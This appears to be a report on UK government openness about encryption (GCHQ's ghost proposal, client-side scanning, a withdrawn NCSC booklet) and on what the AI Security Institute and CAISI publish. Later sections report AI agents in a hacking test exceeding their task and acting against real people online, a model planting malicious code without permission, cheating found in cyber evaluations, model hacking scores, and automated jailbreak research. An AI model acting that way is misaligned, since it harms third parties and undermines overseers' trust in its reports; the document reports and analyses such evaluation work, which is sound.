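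Ian Levy addressed the conflict in public with Crispin Robinson, GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis, or codebreaking. In an essay published on the same day as the rules of the Equities Process, Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, set out six principles for getting at encrypted data:

- The government should seek access only when it has a legitimate need and legal authority, and when no less intrusive method would work.
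- Investigators have to keep up with technology.
- They can't expect to get everything every time.
- No method should give governments "unfettered access" to users' data.
- No method should fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users.
- Transparency is essential.

They rejected a master key held by governments as "catastrophically dumb". Instead, they suggested that a company could silently add the police to a suspect's chat or call. Critics soon named this the ghost proposal.

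Suppose Anna wants to send Ben a message. Her phone gets Ben's public key from the company's server. Anyone can use that key to encrypt a message that only Ben's private key can unlock. Under the proposal, the server would also send a key belonging to the police, and Anna's phone would encrypt the message for them as well. Many apps normally notify users when someone joins a chat or a security code changes, so the company would have to suppress that notice.

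Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines, and wrote that "you don't even have to touch the encryption". They were right in the narrow sense that the mathematics that scrambles the message would be as strong as before. But encryption protects Anna only if her phone encrypts the message for the right people, and the company would be deceiving her about who could read it.

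Levy and Robinson had a better argument about the main alternative, hacking the suspect's phone. To do that, governments need a stock of unreported software flaws, but many people who oppose access to encrypted chats also want governments to report every flaw they find. Levy and Robinson thought it made no sense to demand both.

### Praise for the principles

Levy and Robinson asked experts to criticise each other's work openly, and experts did. Susan Landau, a professor of cyber security at Tufts University in the United States, replied within a month in *Exceptional Access* (Landau, 2018). She wrote that publishing the principles had taken "imagination, courage, and integrity". The promise not to damage users' trust in companies struck her most, because she had not entirely expected it from a signals intelligence agency. She had met both men and described them as technologists who went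 straight to the details of a problem, and she wished American police would do the same.

She still rejected the proposal. Telephone companies had never promised their customers end-to-end encryption, but a messaging company that had promised it would break that promise by adding a hidden listener. She asked who would trust such a system. Changing how phones exchange keys would also make the software more complicated and so more likely to contain mistakes.

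A larger group replied in May 2019. Franklin and Thompson (2019) explain in *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal* that their organisation, the Open Technology Institute, helped to coordinate the 47 signatories: 23 civil society groups, 17 individual experts, and seven companies and trade bodies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp. In the *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019), the signatories welcomed the invitation to a discussion and supported all six principles, but asked GCHQ to abandon the proposal.

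The signatories pointed out that a company can't rewrite its app for one suspect. Everyone uses the same software, so a mistake in the hidden feature could expose every user. They said people would stop trusting the service if they learned that an update had made secret listeners possible. They also argued that the plan would break the principle of transparency, because British law can forbid a company from revealing that it has received such an order.

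Their warning about other governments is the hardest to answer. A company that has never built a way to add a hidden listener can truthfully tell a dictatorship that it can't add one. Once it has built one for Britain, it must either comply or refuse, and the dictatorship can arrest any employees the company has there.

The signatories doubted that rules would stop agencies from misusing the feature, though they did not accuse Levy or Robinson of lying. One signatory, Privacy International, had taken the UK intelligence agencies to court over their bulk collection of data, and the agencies later admitted that they had unlawfully spied on the group. Privacy International's distrust came from GCHQ's conduct, so candour from two technical directors could not remove it.

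Levy welcomed the letter and said that the proposal was only meant "as a starting point for discussion", according to Computing's *Apple, Google and WhatsApp hit out at GCHQ plan to eavesdrop*. Meyer (2019) wrote in *Fortune*'s *British Spies Tried to End Tech's Encryption Debate* that the attempt had "crashed and burned". It did fail to win support for the ghost proposal, but the critics judged the proposal by GCHQ's own principles, which they could do only because GCHQ had published them.

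### Scanning phones for child abuse

The argument resumed over client-side scanning, in which software on a person's phone checks images or text before they are encrypted. Apple had designed such a system in 2021 to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Fourteen computer scientists, including Landau and Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, responded that year with *Bugs in our Pockets*. They concluded that the promise of client-side scanning was "an illusion" and that the scanning would make everyone less secure.

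Levy and Robinson (2022) took the opposite view in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, which they said was not government policy. They divided online child abuse into seven types, from teenagers who willingly exchange pictures to adults who pay to watch live abuse, and argued that each type needs different protections. For grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them, they suggested that a language model on the child's phone could detect a risky conversation and encourage the child to report it to a moderator.

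They also addressed the fear that a government would secretly make the software look for other things, such as political images. They proposed that child protection organisations keep a consistent list of illegal images, with cryptographic checks to show that nobody had added anything else. They admitted that the legal and political problems were probably harder than the technical ones, but found "no reason" why scanning could not be safe in many situations.

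The paper gave figures that governments had not explained clearly before. Companies and others made 29.4 million reports of suspected child abuse to the main American clearing house in 2021. The clearing house passed 102,842 of these to Britain's National Crime Agency, which sent 20,038 to local police. More than 6,500 people were arrested or came in voluntarily for questioning over child abuse offences that year. Levy and Robinson said they could not show how many convictions resulted from the reports, although a high number would have helped their case.

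Anderson (2022) replied in October with *Chat Control or Child Protection?*. He welcomed Levy and Robinson's paper for widening the debate but disputed most of it. He called them the government's "head gamekeeper and head poacher", which sums up the doubts about its motives that the NCSC has faced since it opened.

Anderson wrote that software which judges messages by their text alone often gets at least 5% of them wrong. He put British traffic at a billion messages a day, so a 5% rate of false alarms would mean 50 million a day, more than any team of moderators could read. This is a strong objection to a system that sends every alarm to a moderator, but Levy and Robinson had proposed letting the child decide. Anderson accepted that an alarm under the user's control might well be lawful, but replied that it would still depend on reaching a moderator, and that companies are often bad at answering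 children who ask for help. A child who kept getting false warnings would probably also learn to ignore them.

He also questioned whether GCHQ had chosen the right problem. Most violence against children comes from relatives and other people they know, and he thought social workers, teachers and local police could do more about it than central surveillance. By his rough estimate, the National Crime Agency's reports led to about 750 prosecutions a year, under 3% of all prosecutions for indecent images. He wrote that the intelligence agencies had little expertise in child protection and were unlikely to answer for their failures. He therefore distrusted their competence in this field as well as their motives, and he found the paper's claims about machine learning confused.

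Alec Muffett, a security engineer who had worked on encryption for Facebook Messenger, was just as hostile. In *All Watched Over By Filters Of Loving Grace*, he accused Levy and Robinson of ignoring the privacy of billions of people, but thanked them for bringing "some actual numbers" into the discussion.

Open argument therefore earned limited credit. Landau, the 47 signatories, Anderson and Muffett all welcomed something in what Levy and Robinson had published, but all rejected the conclusions. They credited Levy and Robinson personally for explaining themselves, and did not extend that credit to GCHQ's purposes. These critics had chosen to reply in public, so their views may not be typical of the profession.

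The exchange also had a practical result. Levy and Robinson had asked for a proper way to evaluate scanning tools and mentioned that Rephrain, a British research centre, was working on one. Rephrain later assessed five prototypes that GCHQ and the Home Office had paid for. In *Bugs still considered harmful*, Anderson said Rephrain's report might be worth reading.

### The booklet that disappeared

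In October 2024 the NCSC published *Cyber security tips for barristers, solicitors and legal professionals*, a booklet that directed iPhone users to Advanced Data Protection under the heading "Turn on encryption". This optional setting applies end-to-end encryption to most of what a customer keeps in iCloud, Apple's online storage. When it is on, Apple can't read the encrypted files, and neither can anyone who breaks into Apple's servers or serves the company with a warrant.

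The setting then became the subject of a dispute between Apple and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and security. Law Society of Ireland's *Apple pulls end-to-end encryption in Britain* (2025) and Computer Weekly's *UK cyber security damaged by ‘clumsy Home Office political censorship’* provide most of the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 October 2024 | The NCSC publishes the booklet |
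| Early February 2025 | News emerges that the government has demanded access to encrypted iCloud data, including that of users abroad |
| 21 February | News emerges that Apple is withdrawing the setting from Britain |
| 24 February | The booklet and its web page disappear from the NCSC's site |
| March | Computer Weekly asks why, and gets no answer |

Apple said it was "deeply disappointed" and that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. *Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026) cites Apple's notice, which was still online when accessed in May 2026.

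The NCSC did not announce that it had removed the booklet. Muffett reported the change on his blog after a privacy campaigner, Pat Walshe, noticed it. In *NCSC, GCHQ, UK Gov’t expunge advice to “use Apple encryption” for Barristers*, he worked out that the NCSC had deleted the lawyers' page and redirected its visitors to the guidance for people at high risk. That guidance was a separate page that had existed since at least April 2024 and had lacked advice on encrypting iCloud even then. At first it had looked as though the NCSC had rewritten the page to remove the advice about Apple's setting, and Hougen, in *UK Government Removes Encryption Advice From Websites*, described the change as an edit to the high-risk guidance.

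That page recommended Lockdown Mode, another Apple setting, which makes a phone harder to hack by turning off some of its features. A specialist confirmed to Muffett that Lockdown Mode does not do the same job. A lawyer who turned it on would still be storing files that Apple could read.

### Why did the NCSC remove it?

Part of this has an innocent explanation. Once Apple had withdrawn the setting, British lawyers who had not already turned it on could no longer follow the advice, so any careful editor would have changed that line.

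But the NCSC removed the whole booklet, in which Computer Weekly counted 37 steps. They included making backups, installing updates and encrypting Windows and Mac laptops, all of which was still sound advice. The NCSC could have deleted one line and added a note that Apple no longer offered the setting in Britain. The law allows the government to keep such orders secret, so it may have been unable to discuss its demand, but the note would only have repeated what Apple had said publicly.

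The NCSC would not tell Computer Weekly who had ordered the removal or why. It referred the questions to the Home Office, which did not answer them either. Greenberg, reporting for the technology site DIGIT, found no public notice or statement. It is unclear whether either body has since explained the decision. The referral suggests the NCSC saw the matter as part of the Apple dispute, but it does not prove the Home Office gave the order. A nervous NCSC official could have removed the booklet without any instruction.

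Ian Brown, a cyber security expert, told Computer Weekly that it looked like "clumsy Home Office political censorship". He saw a danger that GCHQ would put surveillance ahead of protecting people. He was not a neutral judge, since he and others had warned about this when the government created the NCSC. But the NCSC had given him an example to cite and had not responded to it. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, had recently advised people at high risk of attack to use end-to-end encryption consistently.

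### Did the silence cost it any trust?

Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers before and after the removal, and the people who complained loudest already distrusted GCHQ on encryption. The reaction of the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, is more useful evidence because the council had worked with the NCSC. It had helped with an NCSC report on cyber threats to lawyers in 2023, and the month before the removal it had warned that its members faced hacking attempts because of their international work. It told Computer Weekly that the NCSC had not notified it of the removal. It planned to ask what had happened and would consider giving barristers a link to the copy of the advice in the National Archives.

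Industry seems to have taken little notice. Sommer and MacColl praised the NCSC to MPs less than five months later, and a company that wants help with ransomware has no particular reason to care about a booklet for barristers. Probably only people who follow encryption closely came to trust the NCSC's honesty and motives less. They had no reason to doubt its technical competence, because its original advice had been good.

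For those people, the removal was worse than the ghost proposal in one respect, because nobody at the NCSC gave a reason for it that they could dispute. Levy and Robinson had given their reasons under their own names, so Landau could explain why they were wrong. Muffett and Brown had no stated reason to respond to, so they guessed that the reason for the 2025 removal was censorship.

The demand to Apple also raised doubts about the principles. Levy and Robinson had written in 2018 that they had drawn up the principles with colleagues from across government, and that these would "constrain any exceptional access solution". If the reports are accurate, the Home Office secretly asked for a way into data that Apple had promised its customers nobody else could read. That is hard to reconcile with transparency, or with preserving the trust between a company and its users. The NCSC did not make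 the demand, but its technical director had published the principles under his name, and researchers had praised him for it.

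## What do government AI institutes publish and withhold?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has never been part of GCHQ, so it does not share the NCSC's main reason for secrecy. The government set it up in November 2023 to test frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and to tell ministers what risks they pose. It was part of the science and technology department, DSIT, until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. AISI and responsibility for AI strategy then moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

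Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called breaking up DSIT a mistake, partly because it spread related work over three departments. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic raised a similar concern, telling SC Magazine UK that AISI and the NCSC depend on working closely together, but that AI and cyber policy are now the responsibility of different parts of government. The move also didn't automatically put AISI under Parliament's intelligence committee, whose remit covers only parts of the Cabinet Office.

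AISI is now closer to the prime minister, who can decide to publish what it tells him. On 30 November 2026 his office released AISI's four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham called for an international agreement on AI the day the letter was released, and the letter helped his case. Publishing it was therefore a weaker test of his openness than publishing a letter that embarrassed him would be.

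### Who speaks for AISI?

AISI publishes the full names of many more of its staff than the NCSC does. Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser who helped to set up AISI, has been its director since August 2026. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government's website has a career history of Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer.

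Researchers also publish under their full names. The *AISI Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of authors. A sceptical reader can look up where they worked and what they published before joining AISI. Full names also help with recruitment, because a researcher who may return to a university or company needs published work to show for their years in government.

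AISI was less open about appointing Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, as interim director in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported the appointment the month after he joined, and AISI confirmed it only when the journalist asked. Beaumont then held the role publicly, and journalists who visited AISI in May 2026 quoted him by name. He has since returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

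Members of Parliament have found AISI harder to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to de Zoete on 7 September 2026 that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to its request for a meeting. AISI had then offered a date in the recess, when members would be away. The committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry into AI and the workforce. De Zoete had only just started as director, so the delay may reflect the change of leadership more than reluctance to answer questions.

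### Software, trends and named models

AISI has released a good deal of its software. In April 2024 it published Inspect, the program its researchers use to test language models, and let anyone use and change it. Inspect gives a model a task and any tools it needs, then scores the answers, sometimes using a second model to mark them. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests. In 2026 it released a tool for following what an AI agent did over a long task and another for deciding when a test has run long enough. Outside researchers can therefore run tests in much the same way as AISI and look for mistakes in its code.

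AISI was less open about what it found using that software. The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". Yet AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that for its first two years the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its first technical post, in May 2024, gave scores for five models but identified them only by colour. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart were publishing joint evaluations of named models.

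AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of those two years of tests, which covered more than 30 models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the government wanted to "build trust, promote openness" and counter hype. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the results are aggregated to show broad trends. Readers can see how fast models are improving as a group, but the results are little help to a hospital choosing between two models.

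In 2026 AISI published more about individual models, including unfavourable results. In September it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in other people's software without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. AISI needs OpenAI's cooperation, so this is good evidence that its agreements with companies allow it to criticise them.

AISI can publish most freely when it studies people rather than hacking. In December 2025, *Science* published an AISI study of how chatbots change political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues had 19 language models discuss more than 700 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with facts, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Outside experts reviewed the paper before publication,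 and another team with enough money could repeat the experiment. AISI published the study even though a propagandist could learn from it, so it doesn't withhold everything that might help someone do harm.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Readers can check much less of AISI's work on a new model's hacking ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so dangerous that it also launched an initiative, worth over $100 million, to secure the world's most important software. AISI published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

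AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. These tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

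AISI was frank about the limits of these tests. Nobody defends the simulated network, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but AISI warned that this did not prove it was bad at such attacks, because it got stuck on the office computers. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and expected a higher limit to produce better results. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%.

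The post does not include the tasks or the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step. AISI has a good reason to keep the tasks private, since a developer could train a model on them and raise its score without making it better at real hacking. The missing transcripts are a bigger loss to outsiders, because readers of the April post can't check whether Mythos Preview cheated in its three complete attacks. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, though this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview cheated in those attacks.

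AISI also doesn't say who decided what to publish. In the post, it does not disclose when it received the model, what its agreement with Anthropic allows it to reveal, whether Anthropic read the text first or who in government approved it. The public knew more about the arrangements for Huawei's laboratory, where GCHQ had the final say if the Oversight Board disagreed.

Outside researchers still disagreed about Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June 2026 and reported one argument from sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. AISI's results partly support the sceptics, because GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks.

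### Why AISI might hold something back

AISI seldom explains what it has left out of a publication, so outsiders have to guess. The likely reasons differ in what it would take for AISI to publish:

| Reason | Possible example | What would allow publication |
|---|---|---|
| Company confidentiality | How a developer's safeguards work | The company's consent, or a law requiring it |
| Dangerous technical detail | Instructions for getting past those safeguards | A fix |
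| Classification | Secret knowledge of weapons used to design a test | A decision to declassify it |
| Unfinished work | An estimate based on a few models | More testing |

Confidentiality matters because AISI has no regulatory power, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) noted. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

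AISI therefore relies on agreements with developers. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. A company that disliked one of AISI's posts could refuse to share its next model without giving a reason. AISI's staff might then avoid awkward subjects without being asked to, and outsiders would probably never find out.

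AISI's access to models can also depend on the American government. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a Lords exchange from that June. A minister said AISI was one of a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. A peer replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both unavailable to anyone who wasn't a US citizen. AISI was testing a Mythos model the following month, so it had evidently kept or regained access.

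AISI publishes some research on dangerous subjects. In February 2026 it announced an automated way to jailbreak the best-defended systems, which means finding inputs that get them to ignore their safeguards. Developers need to know that such an attack exists, although the exact inputs would be more useful to criminals. In October AISI published tests of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from a limited description. If they can, publishing a paper but keeping the code private gives less protection than researchers think.

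Classification affects AISI because some of its tests rely on secrets. AISI's founding document said only governments could run evaluations on national security issues, since these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". A chemist who knows which step in making a nerve agent amateurs usually get wrong can write a very good test, but publishing the question could reveal that step. AISI could still publish the score, as long as it didn't show people which model could help them make one.

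The most innocent reason for withholding a finding is that the work is unfinished, but delay can still do harm. AISI (2026) revealed in May that its staff had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in their estimate the previous November. Over a year, the November rate would make those tasks about 2.8 times as long, and the February rate almost 6 times. By May two new models had beaten both trends, which is an argument for waiting until an estimate settles. But companies deciding how much to spend on security could have used the February figure, even with a warning that it might change.

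### AISI's own security failure

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), released in August, is its most revealing publication of the year and describes the institute's own mistakes. During a hacking test in late July, AI agents went beyond their task and took action against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, mostly with one of Anthropic's models. AISI said its investigation found no resulting harm.

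AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. The developers' misuse filters were also off, which AISI can arrange as a "trusted testing partner". It admitted that it had set up some of the tasks wrongly, had no system designed to watch the test as it ran, and had been too slow to reconsider a risk it had accepted with weaker models. It told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, and contacted others affected. It also planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, though the two had not yet agreed on its scope. In October AISI published an analysis of the model's behaviour and an update on its security, including the work still to do.

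AISI might not have been able to keep this quiet, because some of the activity was on a public website and a member of the public had spotted the malicious code. But it gave far more detail than it needed to. In the same post it called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", a judgement better left to METR. The NCSC, by comparison, never explained why it had removed its booklet for lawyers.

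### What can an information request reach?

The Freedom of Information Act covers DSIT, the department AISI belongs to, so the public doesn't have to rely only on what AISI chooses to publish. DSIT's *Response* (2024) answers a request made on 20 September 2024, which asked how AISI had chosen the guests for an invitation-only conference in San Francisco and how much public money it would spend. DSIT replied within a week and released part of the information. The NCSC would not have had to answer the same questions, because the Act doesn't cover it.

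The Act's exemptions still protect a lot of what AISI holds. *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), a decision by the regulator, the ICO, concerns another part of DSIT's work. The requester wanted information about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment. DSIT released some of it and withheld the rest to protect commercial interests and officials' ability to do their work. The ICO backed DSIT. A request for AISI's correspondence with Anthropic could fail on the same grounds.

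The other case, the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), was about the 2024 general election. DSIT at first cited national security to withhold two parts of the information, but released more during the ICO's investigation. The ICO then rejected the complaint.

Another exemption covers ongoing research that an authority plans to publish, if early release would damage the research. Officials have to weigh the public interest before using this exemption or the commercial one, but not before using Section 23, which covers material linked to GCHQ.

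Suppose a journalist asks the Cabinet Office for AISI's emails about the Mythos Preview post. To withhold the emails with Anthropic under the commercial exemption, officials must explain how release would harm someone's business and why that harm outweighs the public interest. But they can withhold the emails with the NCSC just because it is part of GCHQ, even if those emails only discuss which link to put on the page. As AISI works more with the NCSC, more of its records therefore fall outside the public's right of access.

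### How closely does AISI work with GCHQ?

AISI works with the NCSC a great deal. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said AISI would work with "the national security community" and build on the NCSC's expertise, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. AISI measures how good models are at hacking, and the NCSC turns the results into advice for businesses. The Mythos Preview post ends by referring readers to Cyber Essentials, and the incident report recommends the NCSC's Early Warning service. In spring 2026 the two jointly published a post on how defenders can use advanced AI.

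The NCSC and AISI's best-known joint publication is *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 AISI blog post on whether methods for reporting software flaws would also work for flaws in an AI model's safeguards. It suggests that developers run a disclosure programme, which gives outsiders a way to report a jailbreak, or a bounty programme, which also pays them. The NCSC contributed its existing guidance on software flaws and its own research, according to Professional Security, while AISI drew on its tests of safeguards and its experience judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

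Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports the hope that programmes for disclosing safeguard bypasses would keep safeguards up to date and encourage researchers to report what they found. It also reports warnings that sorting through the reports can take a lot of work, and that a developer without good basic security may mishandle them.

None of this advice depended on secret information, so researchers and companies could judge it for themselves. A year later, researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). GCHQ may also have its own uses for a jailbreak, and it is unclear whether the Equities Process covers flaws in AI safeguards.

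The government also wanted AISI to work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between the government, the innovation company Plexal, Oxford University, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. GCHQ's director joined the laboratory's round table at a security conference in San Francisco in 2025, according to Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential* (2025). Because universities and a private company are involved, at least some of the laboratory's work has to be open to people without security clearance.

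### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency. Anthropic and OpenAI also work with it voluntarily. Some of its most detailed publications are about Chinese models, which it can test without signing an agreement with the developer. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones.

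In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested its successor, Kimi K3, and published preliminary results a week after the model came out. CAISI (2026) includes scores on The Last Ones, which readers can compare with AISI's results from April:

| Model | Published | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
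| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | July | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models | July | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to exploit the flaws, but it never achieved the most serious result, which is running its own code on the target. The leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

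Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. Outsiders could then check its ExploitBench score. They could not check the American scores in the same way, because the institutes tested those models with safeguards off and the public versions have them on. CAISI is an American government body reporting that American models are ahead, so a sceptic in Beijing would most want to check the American scores. The joint work with AISI adds a little credibility, since a second government endorsed the results. AISI also compares testing methods with institutes in other countries, such as Australia's.

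CAISI has partners that do much of their work in secret. In November 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up a task force to test AI models for national security risks. Its members included the Defense Department, the NSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. These partners can test what a model knows about subjects that CAISI could never discuss in public. The Kimi K3 evaluation covers only hacking, and readers can't tell from it whether any of them tested the model for other risks.

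## Did the turn to security change who trusts AI institutes?

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute for its first 15 months. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Earlier that week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Critics linked the two decisions and asked whether the government had stopped caring about harms unrelated to espionage, weapons or crime.

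### What Kyle changed

According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and named the institute's national security partners, including the NCSC and the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

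In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with what the government had promised. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute in 2023, had said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones.

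Kyle and Hogarth were closer to the truth about what the staff had been doing. The titles and summaries of the posts on AISI's blog give a rough comparison:

| Subject | Before the renaming | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons | Tests of leading models | More tests |
| AI escaping human control | Plans for arguing that a system is safe | Tests for self-copying and sabotage, and research grants |
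| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No posts | Posts on both |
| AI's influence on people | One study, on whether people want human-like AI | Four studies, on voters, persuasion, flattery and whether AI admits to being AI |
| Bias | No posts | No posts |

The main addition to the institute's work was crime. Research on how AI influences people grew, and a study of whether chatbots misinform voters is close to what Sunak had in mind when he mentioned misinformation. Kyle dropped a promise on bias that the institute had, at least in public, done little to keep.

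In a letter ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He mentioned a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and work to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly. It is unclear who took over this work when the government broke up the department. Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, so he did not confine the institute to hostile states and criminals. On the government's page about AISI, its mission is still to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of security.

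### The American renaming

Less than four months later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". Kyle had used national security as a reason to narrow his institute's work, while Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as CIO Dive reported. But Lutnick still wanted CAISI to look for threats in American and foreign AI systems, so both institutes went on testing models for security risks.

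The American institute has since changed its name again. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### What a narrow remit can offer

Kyle argued that people would not embrace AI unless the government dealt with its worst dangers. A security remit also helps with testing. A biologist at a defence laboratory can tell AISI's staff whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, and is more likely to do so for an institute whose official purpose is to prevent that.

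The focus on security also has a political advantage. Few politicians object to testing whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons, but any government body that decides what counts as bias will make enemies. Kyle stressed in his written statement to Parliament that deciding this was not the institute's job. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a piece for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie wrote that the American institute's core mission had continued under a new name because lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public supported it.

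AISI has survived two changes of prime minister, but it was still called the AI Safety Institute during the first, so the new name can't fully explain its survival. The new name also didn't satisfy everyone who wanted the government to be more enthusiastic about AI. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology.

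### What the critics feared

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, accepted that protecting national security was an essential duty of government, but objected to cutting bias from AISI's remit without a clear plan for dealing with it elsewhere. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes the fullest version of his statement. In it, he pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats bias and discrimination as well-established harms. Kyle cited the same report ten days later to support his own priorities.

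Birtwistle's case is strong because people have already suffered from biased systems. He told The Independent about scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such harms could turn the public against AI. One could reply that a small institute can't study everything and that another body could do this work better, but it is unclear whether such a body exists.

Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact was more worried about openness. He called security and transparency "mutually reinforcing" and thought the government risked letting the biggest internet platforms make the decisions about AI training data.

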